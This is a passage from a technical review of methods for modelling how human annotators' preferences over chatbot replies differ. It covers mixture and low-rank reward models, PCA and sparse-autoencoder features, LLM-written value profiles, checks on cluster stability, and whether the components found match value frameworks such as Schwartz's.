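The result depends on the starting point. If the initial reward models differ on length instead, EM settles on the length split, even though it fits slightly worse (a log-likelihood of −12.1 against −11.8). Researchers therefore usually run EM from several starting points and keep the best fit. EM doesn't name the groups, so someone has to label them by looking at which replies each reward model scores highly.

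Some mixture models group prompts instead of people. A mixture-of-experts reward model combines several scoring rules, called experts, using weights set by a small network called a router. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examined models whose router receives the prompt but not the annotator's identity. The study trained five experts on Reddit data about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, without topic labels. With ordinary training, the router gave all experts nearly equal weight, and the experts behaved similarly. On average, 61% of the 50 examples where an expert had its highest weights came from one topic. Penalizing even weights and similar experts raised this average to 85%, and the experts then covered all four topics. These experts are interpretable, but they correspond to kinds of question, not groups of annotators.

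### A position for each annotator

Latent-variable models give each annotator a position instead of a group. In variational preference learning, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, one network reads a sample of a person's choices and estimates a short list of numbers, z, along with its uncertainty about them. A reward model then scores replies using both the text and z. Training rewards accurate predictions of the person's choices and penalises estimates of z that stray far from a standard bell curve. The penalty matters most for people who have made few choices, whose estimates stay close to the average. The numbers in z are unlabelled, and researchers who want groups must cluster the estimates separately.

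Ideal-point models place people and replies in the same space, and a person prefers the reply closest to their own position. PAL, by Daiwei Chen and colleagues (2024), works this way and builds each person's position from a few shared prototypes. In one dimension, if the person is at u and the replies are at a and b, we can score each reply by its negative squared distance from the person. The gap between the scores is

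−(a − u)² + (b − u)² = 2u(a − b) − (a² − b²)

This model allows for moderate tastes. Someone whose ideal warmth is 4 out of 10 will prefer a reply at 3 to one at 9, whereas a model that gives warmth a positive weight would always score the warmer reply higher. The two kinds of model are still closely related. The person's position appears only in the first term of the formula, as a personal weight on the difference between replies, and the second term is the same for everyone.

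### Personal weights on shared scores

A low-rank reward model combines a few shared scores with personal weights, as in Eldagla and colleagues' method. LoRe, by Avinandan Bose and colleagues (2025), has this structure, as does the method that Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) present in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Annotator i's reward for reply y to prompt x is

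r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

The φ's are the shared scores and the λ's are the annotator's weights. The difference between two replies' rewards goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual.

To fit the model, Shenfeld and colleagues start with a table that has one row per annotator and one column per pair of replies. With 1,000 annotators, 5,000 pairs and five shared scores, the model describes five million possible choices using 5,000 weights and 25,000 score gaps. They first estimate the weights and score gaps from the available choices using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method. They then train a neural network to compute the shared scores from the text, so that the model also works for new replies. During this training, they adjust the scores and weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new person,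 they keep the scores fixed and estimate only that person's weights, using answers to 10 to 20 questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about those weights.

The output is a set of weights for each person, which is more like a value questionnaire's scores than a group label is. The axes can be rotated as freely here as in Eldagla and colleagues' model, so each shared score can't be assumed to be a dimension with a counterpart in Schwartz's theory.

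### Why a single axis has no fixed meaning

Suppose a low-rank model has two shared scores, one for religious tone and one for length. The middle columns below show the weights for four of the invented annotators. The last two columns describe the same annotators using the alternative axes mentioned earlier, "tone plus length" and "tone minus length".

| Annotator | Tone | Length | Tone plus length | Tone minus length |
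|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Finn | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If reply A is 1 point more religious than reply B and 0.5 points shorter, Carla's gap on the original scores is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5. On the new scores, the replies differ by 0.5 on "plus" and 1.5 on "minus", so her gap is 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. Either way, the model predicts that she chooses A 82% of the time. The two descriptions give the same predictions for every annotator and every pair, so they fit any data equally well.

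In matrix form, if R is any matrix that has an inverse,

λᵀφ = (λᵀR⁻¹)(Rφ)

In this example,

R = [1 1; 1 −1] and R⁻¹ = ½ [1 1; 1 −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Apart from a change of scale, R turns the axes by 45 degrees, the same angle that separates two of Schwartz's axes from the Inglehart-Welzel map. Using the original scores, an analyst would report that Ana and Carla share a taste for religious replies. Using the new ones, the same analyst would report that Ana cares only about one dimension and Carla only about the other.

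Shenfeld and colleagues noticed this ambiguity because it made training unstable, and they added a penalty on large weights. The penalty limits the scale of the weights but doesn't favour any direction, because rotating them leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. Ideal-point models have the same problem, since rotating the whole space doesn't change the distance between any person and any reply.

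Groups are more robust to rotation than axes are. Rotating the weights doesn't change the distances between people, so k-means returns the same clusters. But stretching an axis can change the clusters. If we triple everyone's weight on length and divide the length scores by three, all the predictions stay the same. Ana was equally far from Carla and Dan before, but she is now three times as far from Carla as from Dan, and k-means will group people by length. Researchers can avoid this by clustering people on their predicted choices for a fixed list of pairs, though they still have to decide which pairs to include. These predictions don't depend on the axes.

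Researchers can also name the axes in advance. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of values and has simulated agents compare behaviours on each value separately and overall. Its algorithm learns a score for each value and groups the agents by how they weight the scores. As with Zhang and colleagues' survey, we know what the axes mean only because the researchers supplied them.

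### Groups with written descriptions

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, produce both groups and names, and their method doesn't require people to have rated the same items. It has five steps:

1. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a "value profile", a list of values or beliefs that might explain them. The instructions allow it to speculate.
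2. The researchers pick 100 profiles at random as candidate descriptions of groups.
3. A second language model, trained to predict ratings from profiles, estimates how probable each person's ratings are under each candidate.
4. The algorithm looks for the two, four or eight candidates that predict best when each person gets the one that suits them. It replaces one candidate at a time until no replacement improves the fit.
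5. New people join the group whose profile best predicts some of their ratings, and the researchers test the predictions on the rest.

Steps 3 and 4 resemble EM, except that each person belongs entirely to one group.

Sorensen and colleagues measure success by how much a group label reduces the prediction loss, the same −log P penalty that reward models use. In DICES, where 160 people judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic, the loss was 0.668 with no information about the person and 0.563 with up to 16 of the person's own ratings, so those ratings carried about 0.105 of usable information. Assigning people to two groups lowered the loss to 0.605, which kept 60% of that information. The table gives the share kept in all six datasets. A negative figure means the group labels made predictions slightly worse.

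| Dataset | What people judged | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 60% | 88% | 93% |
| OpinionQA | US political and social questions | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| Hate speech (Kumar and colleagues) | Toxicity of online comments | −5% | 37% | 46% |
| ValuePrism | Morality of actions | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Habermas | UK political questions | −4% | −19% | −14% |
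| PRISM | Chatbot replies | 131% | 114% | 5% |

According to the paper's main text, two groups kept 51% of the usable information in OpinionQA, but the losses in its appendix work out to 56%. Either way, two groups kept most of it in DICES and OpinionQA, and almost none in the hate speech and ValuePrism data. Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a value, right or duty rather than a person, and it would be surprising if eight groups could summarise more than 4,000 of those.

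The PRISM figures matter most for this comparison, but they are too noisy to use. Filtering left only about six choices per person. Even the maximum number of examples reduced the loss by only 0.009, roughly the size of the measurement error, so the percentages compare one very uncertain number with another. They neither show nor rule out that PRISM annotators fall into two groups.

In DICES, the written profiles describe something narrower than values. One group has "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and a narrow definition of toxicity. The other reacts strongly to hostility and is sensitive to potential harm. As with the annotators who judged sexism, these look like two halves of a single scale. With four groups, the profiles add some finer distinctions, such as how much context matters. The groups cut across age, gender, race, education and country.

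The profiles also contain guesses that can't explain the split between the groups. For example, both DICES profiles describe someone who puts intention ahead of impact. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the language model may pick one arbitrarily. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, improved predictions in DICES, but profiles written by two smaller models made them worse. A current model might do better.

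The appendix repeats the toxicity profiles under other datasets, apparently by mistake, so the paper's main text is a better guide to the other groups. In OpinionQA, one group consisted almost entirely of conservatives and the other mostly of liberals, although the algorithm had no information about their politics. This is the clearest case of a method recovering a familiar social division, but OpinionQA is an opinion survey, so the questions were political. A single question about ideology also reduced the loss slightly more than the two groups did (0.091 against 0.088). In PRISM, the profiles contrasted a preference for simplicity with one for nuanced and comprehensive answers.

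### Principal components of replies

The remaining methods start with replies instead of people. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Decomposed Reward Models, built from about 550,000 comparisons by people and AI models. A language model turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content (2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model). The researchers subtract the rejected reply's embedding from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward model.

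PCA makes almost no use of the annotators' choices. It works from the average of zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the chosen and rejected replies. Swapping the two replies changes z to −z, which leaves zzᵀ the same. Choices therefore affect the result only through the average of z, which PCA subtracts at the start. The components show how replies vary, whether or not anyone cares about the variation. PCA also doesn't determine which end of a component is preferred, so Luo and colleagues consider both signs.

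They matched components to attributes by testing the first 100 on two benchmarks. With the smaller of their two reward models, one component picked the more humorous reply 96% of the time and also tied for best on user-friendliness. Another was best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Even for the best of 100 components, 96% is far too high to be luck. However, a component that comes first on two attributes doesn't have one obvious name. The first component was the best overall, so it may partly reflect general quality.

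Random directions also worked well. Luo and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of 100 directions to five examples per attribute. The principal components reached an average accuracy of 90%, and the better of two sets of random directions reached 85%, compared with 71% for a single conventional reward model. Much of the benefit seems to come from having many directions to combine, so there is less reason to think that each principal component is a real human preference. The researchers note that they didn't inspect every component by hand or work with psychologists. Nobody has yet compared these components with a value framework, and the data wouldn't show which people differ on them.

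### Features from sparse autoencoders

PCA can mix several ideas in one component because it chooses components only by how much variation they capture. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for features that are easier to describe. They also start with the difference between two replies' embeddings, but they pass it through a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to reconstruct the difference using only about four of its 32 features for a typical pair. This sparsity helps fix the axes, because rotating the features would usually spread each difference over more of them.

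A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the replies. The researchers keep only descriptions that pass a check on other pairs. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. Movva and colleagues add in the version published in 2026 that, without this control, features that resemble length appear among the preferences.

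The method was applied to seven datasets after questions with objectively correct answers were removed. It produced 160 features with acceptable descriptions, 98 of which had a statistically clear effect on choices.

| Dataset | Features | With a clear effect | Some of the largest effects on the chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | Prose instead of lists (−48), direct and practical answers (+36) |
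| Reddit | 25 | 12 | Concise, direct advice (+31), long explanations or anecdotes (+29) |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | Uncertain or evasive answers (−14), help with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | Informative answers of several sentences (+44), answering only "yes" (−32) |
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | Refusals (−31), cautious and noncommittal framing (−21) |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | Fluent language (+43), direct and relevant answers (+41) |
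| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | Fulfilling harmful requests (−34), advice on getting away with wrongdoing (−30) |

Most of these features concern helpfulness, format, tone or safety. Even in PRISM, where many prompts were about values, the features described whether the reply engaged with the subject. Annotators favoured replies that addressed abortion with substantive information (+11) and disliked replies that declined to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14). No PRISM feature distinguished replies that supported abortion from replies that opposed it, or religious replies from secular ones. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models learned little about the Inglehart-Welzel axes from PRISM's replies.

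The features that most resemble values come from Community Alignment. Annotators favoured "traditional, cautious choices that respect authority" (+17), which resembles Schwartz's conservation values or the authority foundation. But they also favoured replies that did not emphasise tradition, history or cultural heritage (+6). Both features could be labelled "tradition", yet annotators favoured it in one case and not in the other. Perhaps the first feature is about prudence and the second about irrelevant historical detail.

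The sustainability result shows more clearly that people's choices may not reflect their values. Replies that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the dataset's annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and found that the sustainability advice often had little to do with the request. One user wanted help building a website, and the losing reply told them to consider the site's environmental impact. People who care deeply about the environment could easily reject that reply as irrelevant.

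The features describe replies, but Movva and colleagues used the annotator identities in Community Alignment to estimate how much each feature's effect varied between annotators. They assumed that each feature's effects follow a bell curve across annotators, and estimated the curve's average and standard deviation.

| Feature | Average effect | Standard deviation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
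| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Direct, practical answers | +0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |

Annotators disagreed far more about lists than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. They also estimate that about 10% favour replies that emphasise sustainability and 11% favour replies with cultural or spiritual reflections. An algorithm that clustered these annotators by the strength of their disagreements would probably find a split over formatting before one over values. The value-like differences aren't negligible, though. The effects of sustainability and of cultural or spiritual reflections varied with annotators' politics, and the effect of the traditional,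 authority-respecting feature varied by country.

### Categories written by a language model

A language model can also propose reasons for each choice. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from the public site Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and asked why someone might have preferred the winning reply. Basic clean-up left 4,469 distinct phrases. GPT-4o sorted these into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons.

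A comparison could have several categories. The most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%), relevance (15%), engagement (11%) and innovation (5%). Nearly everyone wants most of these from a chatbot. GPT-4o also had instructions to phrase each reason as wanting more of something, so the list doesn't show who would want less.

More than 89% of the 4,469 phrases fall into the 21 categories. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this as capturing 89% of "preference variation across individuals", but their method doesn't use annotators' identities, so it can't measure variation across individuals. When the researchers asked 50 people to explain other people's choices, only 8% of the answers were "other reason(s)". That suggests the categories sound plausible, but it doesn't show that they capture differences between people, because two people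 who always disagree could both give "clarity" as their reason.

### How many components resemble a value

The table counts a component as resembling a value only if its description names something one of the frameworks treats as a value. The counts involve judgement and cover only components that the papers describe.

| Source of the components | What they are about | How many resemble a value |
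|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, five experts | Subject of the question | 0 of 5 |
| Luo and colleagues, nine attributes matched to components | Chat quality, safety, reasoning, usability, creativity, rigour, humour | 0 of 9 |
| Movva and colleagues, Community Alignment | Directness, format, topics, some values | 5 of 31 |
| Movva and colleagues, six other datasets | Directness, length, format, tone, refusals | 0 of 129 |
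| Vodrahalli and colleagues, 14 categories named in the main text | Quality, style, humour | At most 2 of 14 |
| Sorensen and colleagues, two groups in DICES | Sensitivity to toxicity | 0 of 2 |
| Sorensen and colleagues, two groups in OpinionQA | Political ideology | 2 of 2, if ideology counts |
| Sorensen and colleagues, groups in PRISM | Simple or detailed answers | None |

The five features in Community Alignment concern respect for tradition and authority, cultural heritage, community ties, social justice and sustainability. A more generous reading would add about eight others, such as luxury (Schwartz's power over resources) and off-the-beaten-path recommendations (stimulation). The two possible categories in Vodrahalli and colleagues' list are "diversity" and "environment", though "environment" may not mean nature.

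Safety features are the hardest to classify. An annotator who rejects a response that helps with a violent request may be acting on the care foundation, and one who rejects sexual content may be acting on purity. But either may also be following the annotation instructions or their own idea of what a chatbot is for. If safety features counted as values, the totals for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF would rise considerably.

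Value-like components appeared mainly where researchers had built values into the data, through political questions in OpinionQA and deliberately varied replies in Community Alignment. They may be rare elsewhere partly because the replies differed little in values.

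## Whether differences between annotators are stable enough to cluster

Any method that groups annotators will return groups even if no real ones exist, so we first need to know whether annotators differ consistently from one set of choices to the next. There is little evidence of lasting differences in PRISM and Community Alignment, and the clearest evidence is for differences in preferred length and formatting.

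### Clusters in a single bell curve

Suppose annotators differ only in how much weight they give to a religious tone, and their weights follow a bell curve. They form no distinct groups, because most are near the middle and the numbers thin out smoothly on both sides. K-means still divides them into as many clusters as the analyst requests.

| Clusters requested | Average weight in each cluster | Share of variation between people explained |
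|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.80, 0.80 | 64% |
| 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 81% |
| 4 | −1.51, −0.45, 0.45, 1.51 | 88% |

An analyst could describe the first row as a religious group and a secular group that together explain 64% of the variation. This share rises with every added cluster, so it can't be used to choose the number of clusters. With three clusters, the averages are evenly spaced, much like the shares of texts that the annotators labelled sexist (22%, 44% and 64%).

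When annotators differ in two tastes instead of one, the bell curve becomes a two-dimensional cloud of points. If the cloud is round, k-means can split it in half equally well in any direction, so the split it finds depends on chance variation in the sample. If the cloud is longer in one direction, k-means cuts across the long axis, so the clusters reflect whichever taste varies most.

The number of clusters researchers choose also affects the result. In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used k-means to form 20 clusters from the topics participants mentioned when describing an ideal chatbot. They got separate clusters for "fact-based and true information", "factual truthfulness" and "honesty and not lying", which k-means might well have merged if they had chosen ten.

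### Three checks

One check is to run the same clustering algorithm on the real data and on simulated data with no groups, then see whether the real annotators split more cleanly. If the simulated annotators follow a single normal distribution, two clusters explain 64% of the variation. That share would rise to 81% for two equal groups whose averages lie four within-group standard deviations apart, but only to 68% for groups two standard deviations apart. The simulated data also need the right shape, because two clusters explain 75% of the variation when annotators are spread evenly along a scale with no gaps.

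Another check is whether the clusters are stable under resampling. The analyst clusters two random halves of the annotators separately, uses each result to sort all the annotators, and counts how many are placed in the same group both times. When annotators differ about equally in every direction, the two results usually disagree because they divide people along different directions. But when annotators differ mainly along one continuous scale, the results readily agree because both divide it near the middle. Agreement therefore shows that the analysis is repeatable, but not that there are separate groups.

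It is more informative to split each person's choices in half and see whether the person lands in the same group twice. If the two scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, the probability of falling on the same side of the middle both times is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The share of people who would stay in the same group is 50% when the correlation (r) is 0, 67% when r is 0.5 and 80% when r is 0.8, so even at 0.8 a fifth would change groups.

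The last check uses choices held out from fitting. A model of one person's preferences should predict that person's held-out choices better than a pooled model or a model of somebody else's preferences does. Passing this check wouldn't show whether people form groups or vary along scales. But if personal models predict no better than the pooled one, there is little reason to trust groups built from them.

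### Separating shared and personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues ran the held-out check on both datasets, using a method they call Reward Basis Decomposition. Like LoRe, it gives each annotator personal weights on a few shared scores. It then writes those weights as a sum:

λ_i = λ̄ + δ_i

The shared part, λ̄, is the same for every annotator, and the personal part, δ_i, is annotator i's difference from it. The six invented annotators have average weights of 0 on religious tone and 0.33 on length. Carla's weights are 1 and −1, so if the shared part equals the average, her personal part is 1 and −1.33.

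The method fits the shared and personal parts together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the size of each part. Setting every δ_i to zero leaves a pooled reward model, so the change in held-out accuracy measures how much the personal parts contribute. Rotating the axes does not affect this test because it leaves the predictions unchanged.

Eldagla and colleagues used 200 annotators from Community Alignment who each had at least 50 usable pairs of English replies, with a median of 225. They also used 1,029 annotators from PRISM, with roughly a tenth as much data per person. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, turned every reply into a list of 4,096 numbers.

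On Community Alignment, the original Skywork model predicted 64% of held-out choices and the fitted model predicted 67%. The shared part accounted for the whole improvement, and removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Weakening or dropping the penalty on the personal parts made no difference, nor did keeping only the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs each.

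The researchers also tested the method on new annotators by fitting the shared scores on 140 people, then learning personal weights for the other 60. Using these weights was never more accurate than using the shared part alone. Accuracy was 1.2 points lower with five pairs per person and 0.5 points lower with 50.

### Planted preferences

A null result like this could mean that annotators don't differ consistently or that the method can't detect consistent differences. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested the method on differences they had created themselves.

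In a first test, 60 simulated annotators, who each liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, judged replies from the same pool of 1,200. An annotator's own direction (the combination of scores that the method learned for them) predicted their choices more accurately than another annotator's direction did, by an average of 0.40 over four runs. The same comparison on PRISM and Community Alignment showed a gain of about zero.

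They then added an artificial preference to PRISM itself. They divided users into two groups, assigned the groups opposite tastes, and altered the numbers representing the replies so that each group's choices followed its taste. This raised the method's held-out accuracy from 0.54 to 0.83, and the method matched 99% of users to the correct group.

| Data | Accuracy with one direction for everyone | Accuracy with personal directions |
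|---|---|---|
| Simulated annotators | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with a planted preference | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM without it | 57% | 54% |
| Community Alignment | 67% | 67% |

These controls make it unlikely that PRISM contains two large groups whose opposite tastes dominate their choices, but the planted preferences were very strong. The simulated annotators never made mistakes, and the researchers left out pairs of replies that an annotator would have liked almost equally. In PRISM, the weakest planted signal they report was half the size of the typical total difference between two replies. A random direction among 4,096 dimensions carries about 1/64 of that difference, so the planted signal was about 32 times larger than a random direction's share. Directions that correspond to a recognisable quality probably carry more than random ones, but a taste for traditional advice could still produce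 a far weaker signal than any in the test.

Eldagla and colleagues accept that their result doesn't exclude weak preferences, or preferences that the method's numbers represent in some other way. They used only one model to produce those numbers. Restricting Community Alignment to English also probably removed much of the variation between countries, which matters for a comparison with the Inglehart-Welzel axes. Even under good conditions, the method matched only about half of the simulated annotators to their own planted direction, so it has trouble identifying individuals.

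The shared part was much more reproducible. The researchers split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted the shared part separately on each. The two versions' scores correlated at 0.92 on held-out pairs, although their directions were quite different, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 (1 would mean identical). Tests of whether a preference dimension is stable should therefore compare its predictions as well as its direction.

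### A formatting error in LoRe

Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in the code released for LoRe, whose earlier results had seemed to show that personal weights predict choices very well. The code stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, which left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected text, so a model could identify the chosen reply from the punctuation. Held-out accuracy was about 0.98 with the error and about 0.59 after they corrected it, no better than the original reward model. They report that the LoRe team confirmed the problem in private correspondence.

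Testing on held-out replies did not catch the problem, because those replies had the same brackets. The corrected LoRe still overfits on Community Alignment, where it predicts 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but 61% of the others. Its personal weights largely reflect the specific choices in the training data, so clustering them would group people by what they happened to judge.

### Real differences that short histories hide

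Personal preferences can be real without improving predictions. Chen and colleagues used PRISM to estimate how much the weight on each of 12 text features varies between people and between one person's conversations. They found lasting differences between people on five features, none of which is a value in Schwartz's sense. The largest difference was for length, which had an average weight of 0.23 and a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter replies, other things being equal. The next largest differences were for refusals, coherence, the density of names and numbers, and lists and headings.

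For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets correlated at only 0.021 on average. By the formula above, if an analyst split people into two groups at the middle, once with each set of weights, 51% of people would land in the same group both times.

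We should expect a correlation that low from such short histories. Chen and colleagues simulated participants who differed by exactly the estimated amounts, and the correlations between halves still ranged from 0.006 to 0.044. Doubling the differences raised them to at most 0.133. The simulated correlation for length was 0.044, with about three conversations per half. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a correlation of 0.70 would take about 50 times as many, or around 150 per half. PRISM participants held six in total, and Zhang and colleagues report that the median Community Alignment annotator held 26. The best source of personal information improved Chen and colleagues' held-out predictions by only 0.13 percentage points, which is unsurprising given so few conversations.

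### Bringing PRISM participants back

PRISM-X, published in May 2026, tested personalized chatbots on the people they were personalized for. In September 2025, about two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. The generic version was Llama 3.1 8B. Kirk and colleagues trained a second version on the pooled PRISM ratings, and a third on the same ratings with a short learned code for each participant, in effect a set of personal weights. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the participant in its instructions.

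Each participant had conversations about four subjects: one they chose, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing. All four chatbots answered the same opening message, and the participant picked a favourite. After at least two more minutes of conversation, they ranked the chatbots and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | Favourite after the first reply | Rating compared with the generic version |
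|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings and a personal code | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled ratings only | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Most of the benefit came from training on other people's ratings. The personal code added 1.46 points to the rating, a small but statistically significant gain, and did not significantly change which chatbot people ranked first. The experiment may understate the benefit of personal data, since each person gave few ratings and those were two years old. It may also overstate the benefit, because no participant tried a chatbot with somebody else's code, so part of the 1.46 points could come from a better training method rather than from a match to the individual. Eldagla and colleagues designed their comparison with another person's direction to detect this problem.

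### Do people repeat their choices?

PRISM-X also offers some evidence on whether preferences last. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the description of an ideal chatbot they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. This test is easy to pass, because people may agree with a description simply because they wrote it, and 47% edited the text when given the chance. The descriptions also mostly concern a chatbot's manner. The researchers sorted them into six dimensions: brevity, factual reliability, politeness, neutrality, content restrictions and warmth. Stable preferences about brevity or politeness would not make participants' choices a stable measure of their values.

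The study measured the same judgement in two ways within a session, and the highest-rated chatbot was also ranked first only 69% of the time. Some of the inconsistency in preference data therefore arises within minutes. The study did not ask participants to repeat their old choices.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Ten people are too few for a general estimate, but analysts can't drop the weak choices if their dataset doesn't record how strong each preference was.

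An annotator can have a preference and still choose inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, which they consider a measurable weak preference. If that person's choices are independent, any two will agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Enough repeated choices would reveal the preference, but they would not help with an annotator who has no view and answers at random. A single choice from each annotator is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

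### The gain from one personal weight

Movva and colleagues did find a reliable gain from personal weights on Community Alignment. They fitted a pooled model to annotators who had made fewer than 100 choices. For each of the more active annotators, they then adjusted only the weight on prose instead of lists, using between one and 16 of the person's conversations, and tested the result on the rest.

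With 16 conversations, the adjustment raised AUC by up to 1.1%. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen winning case above a randomly chosen losing one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The pooled features reached about 0.69 on this dataset, so the largest gain was roughly 0.01.

| | Eldagla and colleagues | Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What could differ between people | Weights on several learned scores | One weight, on prose instead of lists |
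| Annotators | 200 with at least 50 pairs in English | The more active annotators, also in English |
| Data per person | Median of 225 pairs, some held out | Up to 16 conversations |
| Limit on personal weights | One penalty on the whole personal part | Pull towards the pooled weight, set by how much people differ on this feature |
| Measure | Share of choices predicted correctly | AUC |
| Gain | About zero | Up to 1.1% |

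The amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference, because Movva and colleagues found a gain with less data per person. At the dataset's usual rate, 16 conversations contain about 40 choices. The 225 pairs probably come from about 75 choices, since one choice among four replies can yield three pairs.

The choice of feature seems more important. The one-feature model had to estimate only one number per person, because its feature had already been picked from 31 as the one on which annotators differed most. Eldagla and colleagues' method had to discover what people disagree about as well as where each person stands, and every extra weight adds noise. A related difference is in regularization, which restrains the personal weights. A single penalty can't easily allow the large differences over lists while suppressing everything else, and trying many penalty strengths, as Eldagla and colleagues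 did, would not solve this.

The measures also differ, because accuracy changes only when a personal weight reverses the predicted winner, while AUC can improve when the model becomes more confident in correct predictions or less confident in wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in PRISM, where personal weights improved predictions of how high a rating would be but not of which reply would win.

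The results suggest that Reward Basis Decomposition missed a real difference, because annotators in Community Alignment disagree about lists and the method gained nothing from it. It could as easily have missed disagreements over values, which are smaller. Annotators differed about half as much over sustainability as over lists. For small effects, the gain in prediction grows roughly with the square of such differences, so a personal weight on sustainability might add about a quarter as much as one on lists, or 0.3%. Movva and colleagues didn't test this because they deliberately personalised a harmless matter of style, not politics or values.

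### Claims about value groups after a null result

Given these results, an analyst who clusters PRISM annotators and labels one group "traditional" needs more support for that label than a plausible description of the replies the group prefers. A model that uses the groups should predict held-out choices better than a pooled model does, and better than the same model with annotators shuffled between groups. It should still outperform the pooled model when the pooled model includes each annotator's own weights for length and formatting.

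A failure to find personal directions doesn't rule out groups, since a group's tastes can be estimated from all its members together. The value profiles that improved predictions in DICES show that this can work when everyone answers similar questions. But the algorithm still has to assign each person to a group using that person's own choices. If two equally large groups pick a traditional reply 60% and 40% of the time when one is available, three such choices per person, roughly what PRISM may offer, would put at best 65% of people in the right group. The median Community Alignment annotator judged 67 sets of replies. If 60% of those sets include a traditional reply, that gives about 40 such choices, enough to put about 90% of people in the right group, provided that nothing else affects the choices. Community Alignment is therefore the better dataset for finding groups, but Eldagla and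 colleagues did not fit a model with a few discrete groups to it.

Nor is the null result evidence that annotators share the same values, since many of the replies they judged barely differed in values.

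## How to test whether clusters and value dimensions agree

Stable groups or scales derived from annotators' choices may resemble a value framework only as a side effect of something else. People in a "traditional" cluster may score high on a questionnaire's tradition scale because they score high on every scale, or because they are older. A fair test must be able to produce results that count against a match. Psychologists have had a procedure for this since 1959, and it needs few changes to work for AI preference data.

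### Two values, two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every score depends on both the trait and the method used to measure it. A tradition score from a questionnaire reflects both how much someone values tradition and how freely they give high ratings. A tradition score from choices between AI replies may also reflect a preference for long answers. To separate these influences, researchers measure several traits by several methods and put the correlations between all the scores in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

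The matrix below uses invented figures for two values, tradition and achievement. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and those in bold compare two measures of the same value.

| | Questionnaire: tradition | Questionnaire: achievement | Choices: tradition | Choices: achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: tradition | (0.70) | | | |
| Questionnaire: achievement | 0.20 | (0.70) | | |
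| Choices: tradition | **0.26** | 0.05 | (0.40) | |
| Choices: achievement | 0.04 | **0.26** | 0.15 | (0.40) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

- The bold figures should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is convergent validity, or agreement between different methods that are meant to measure the same thing.
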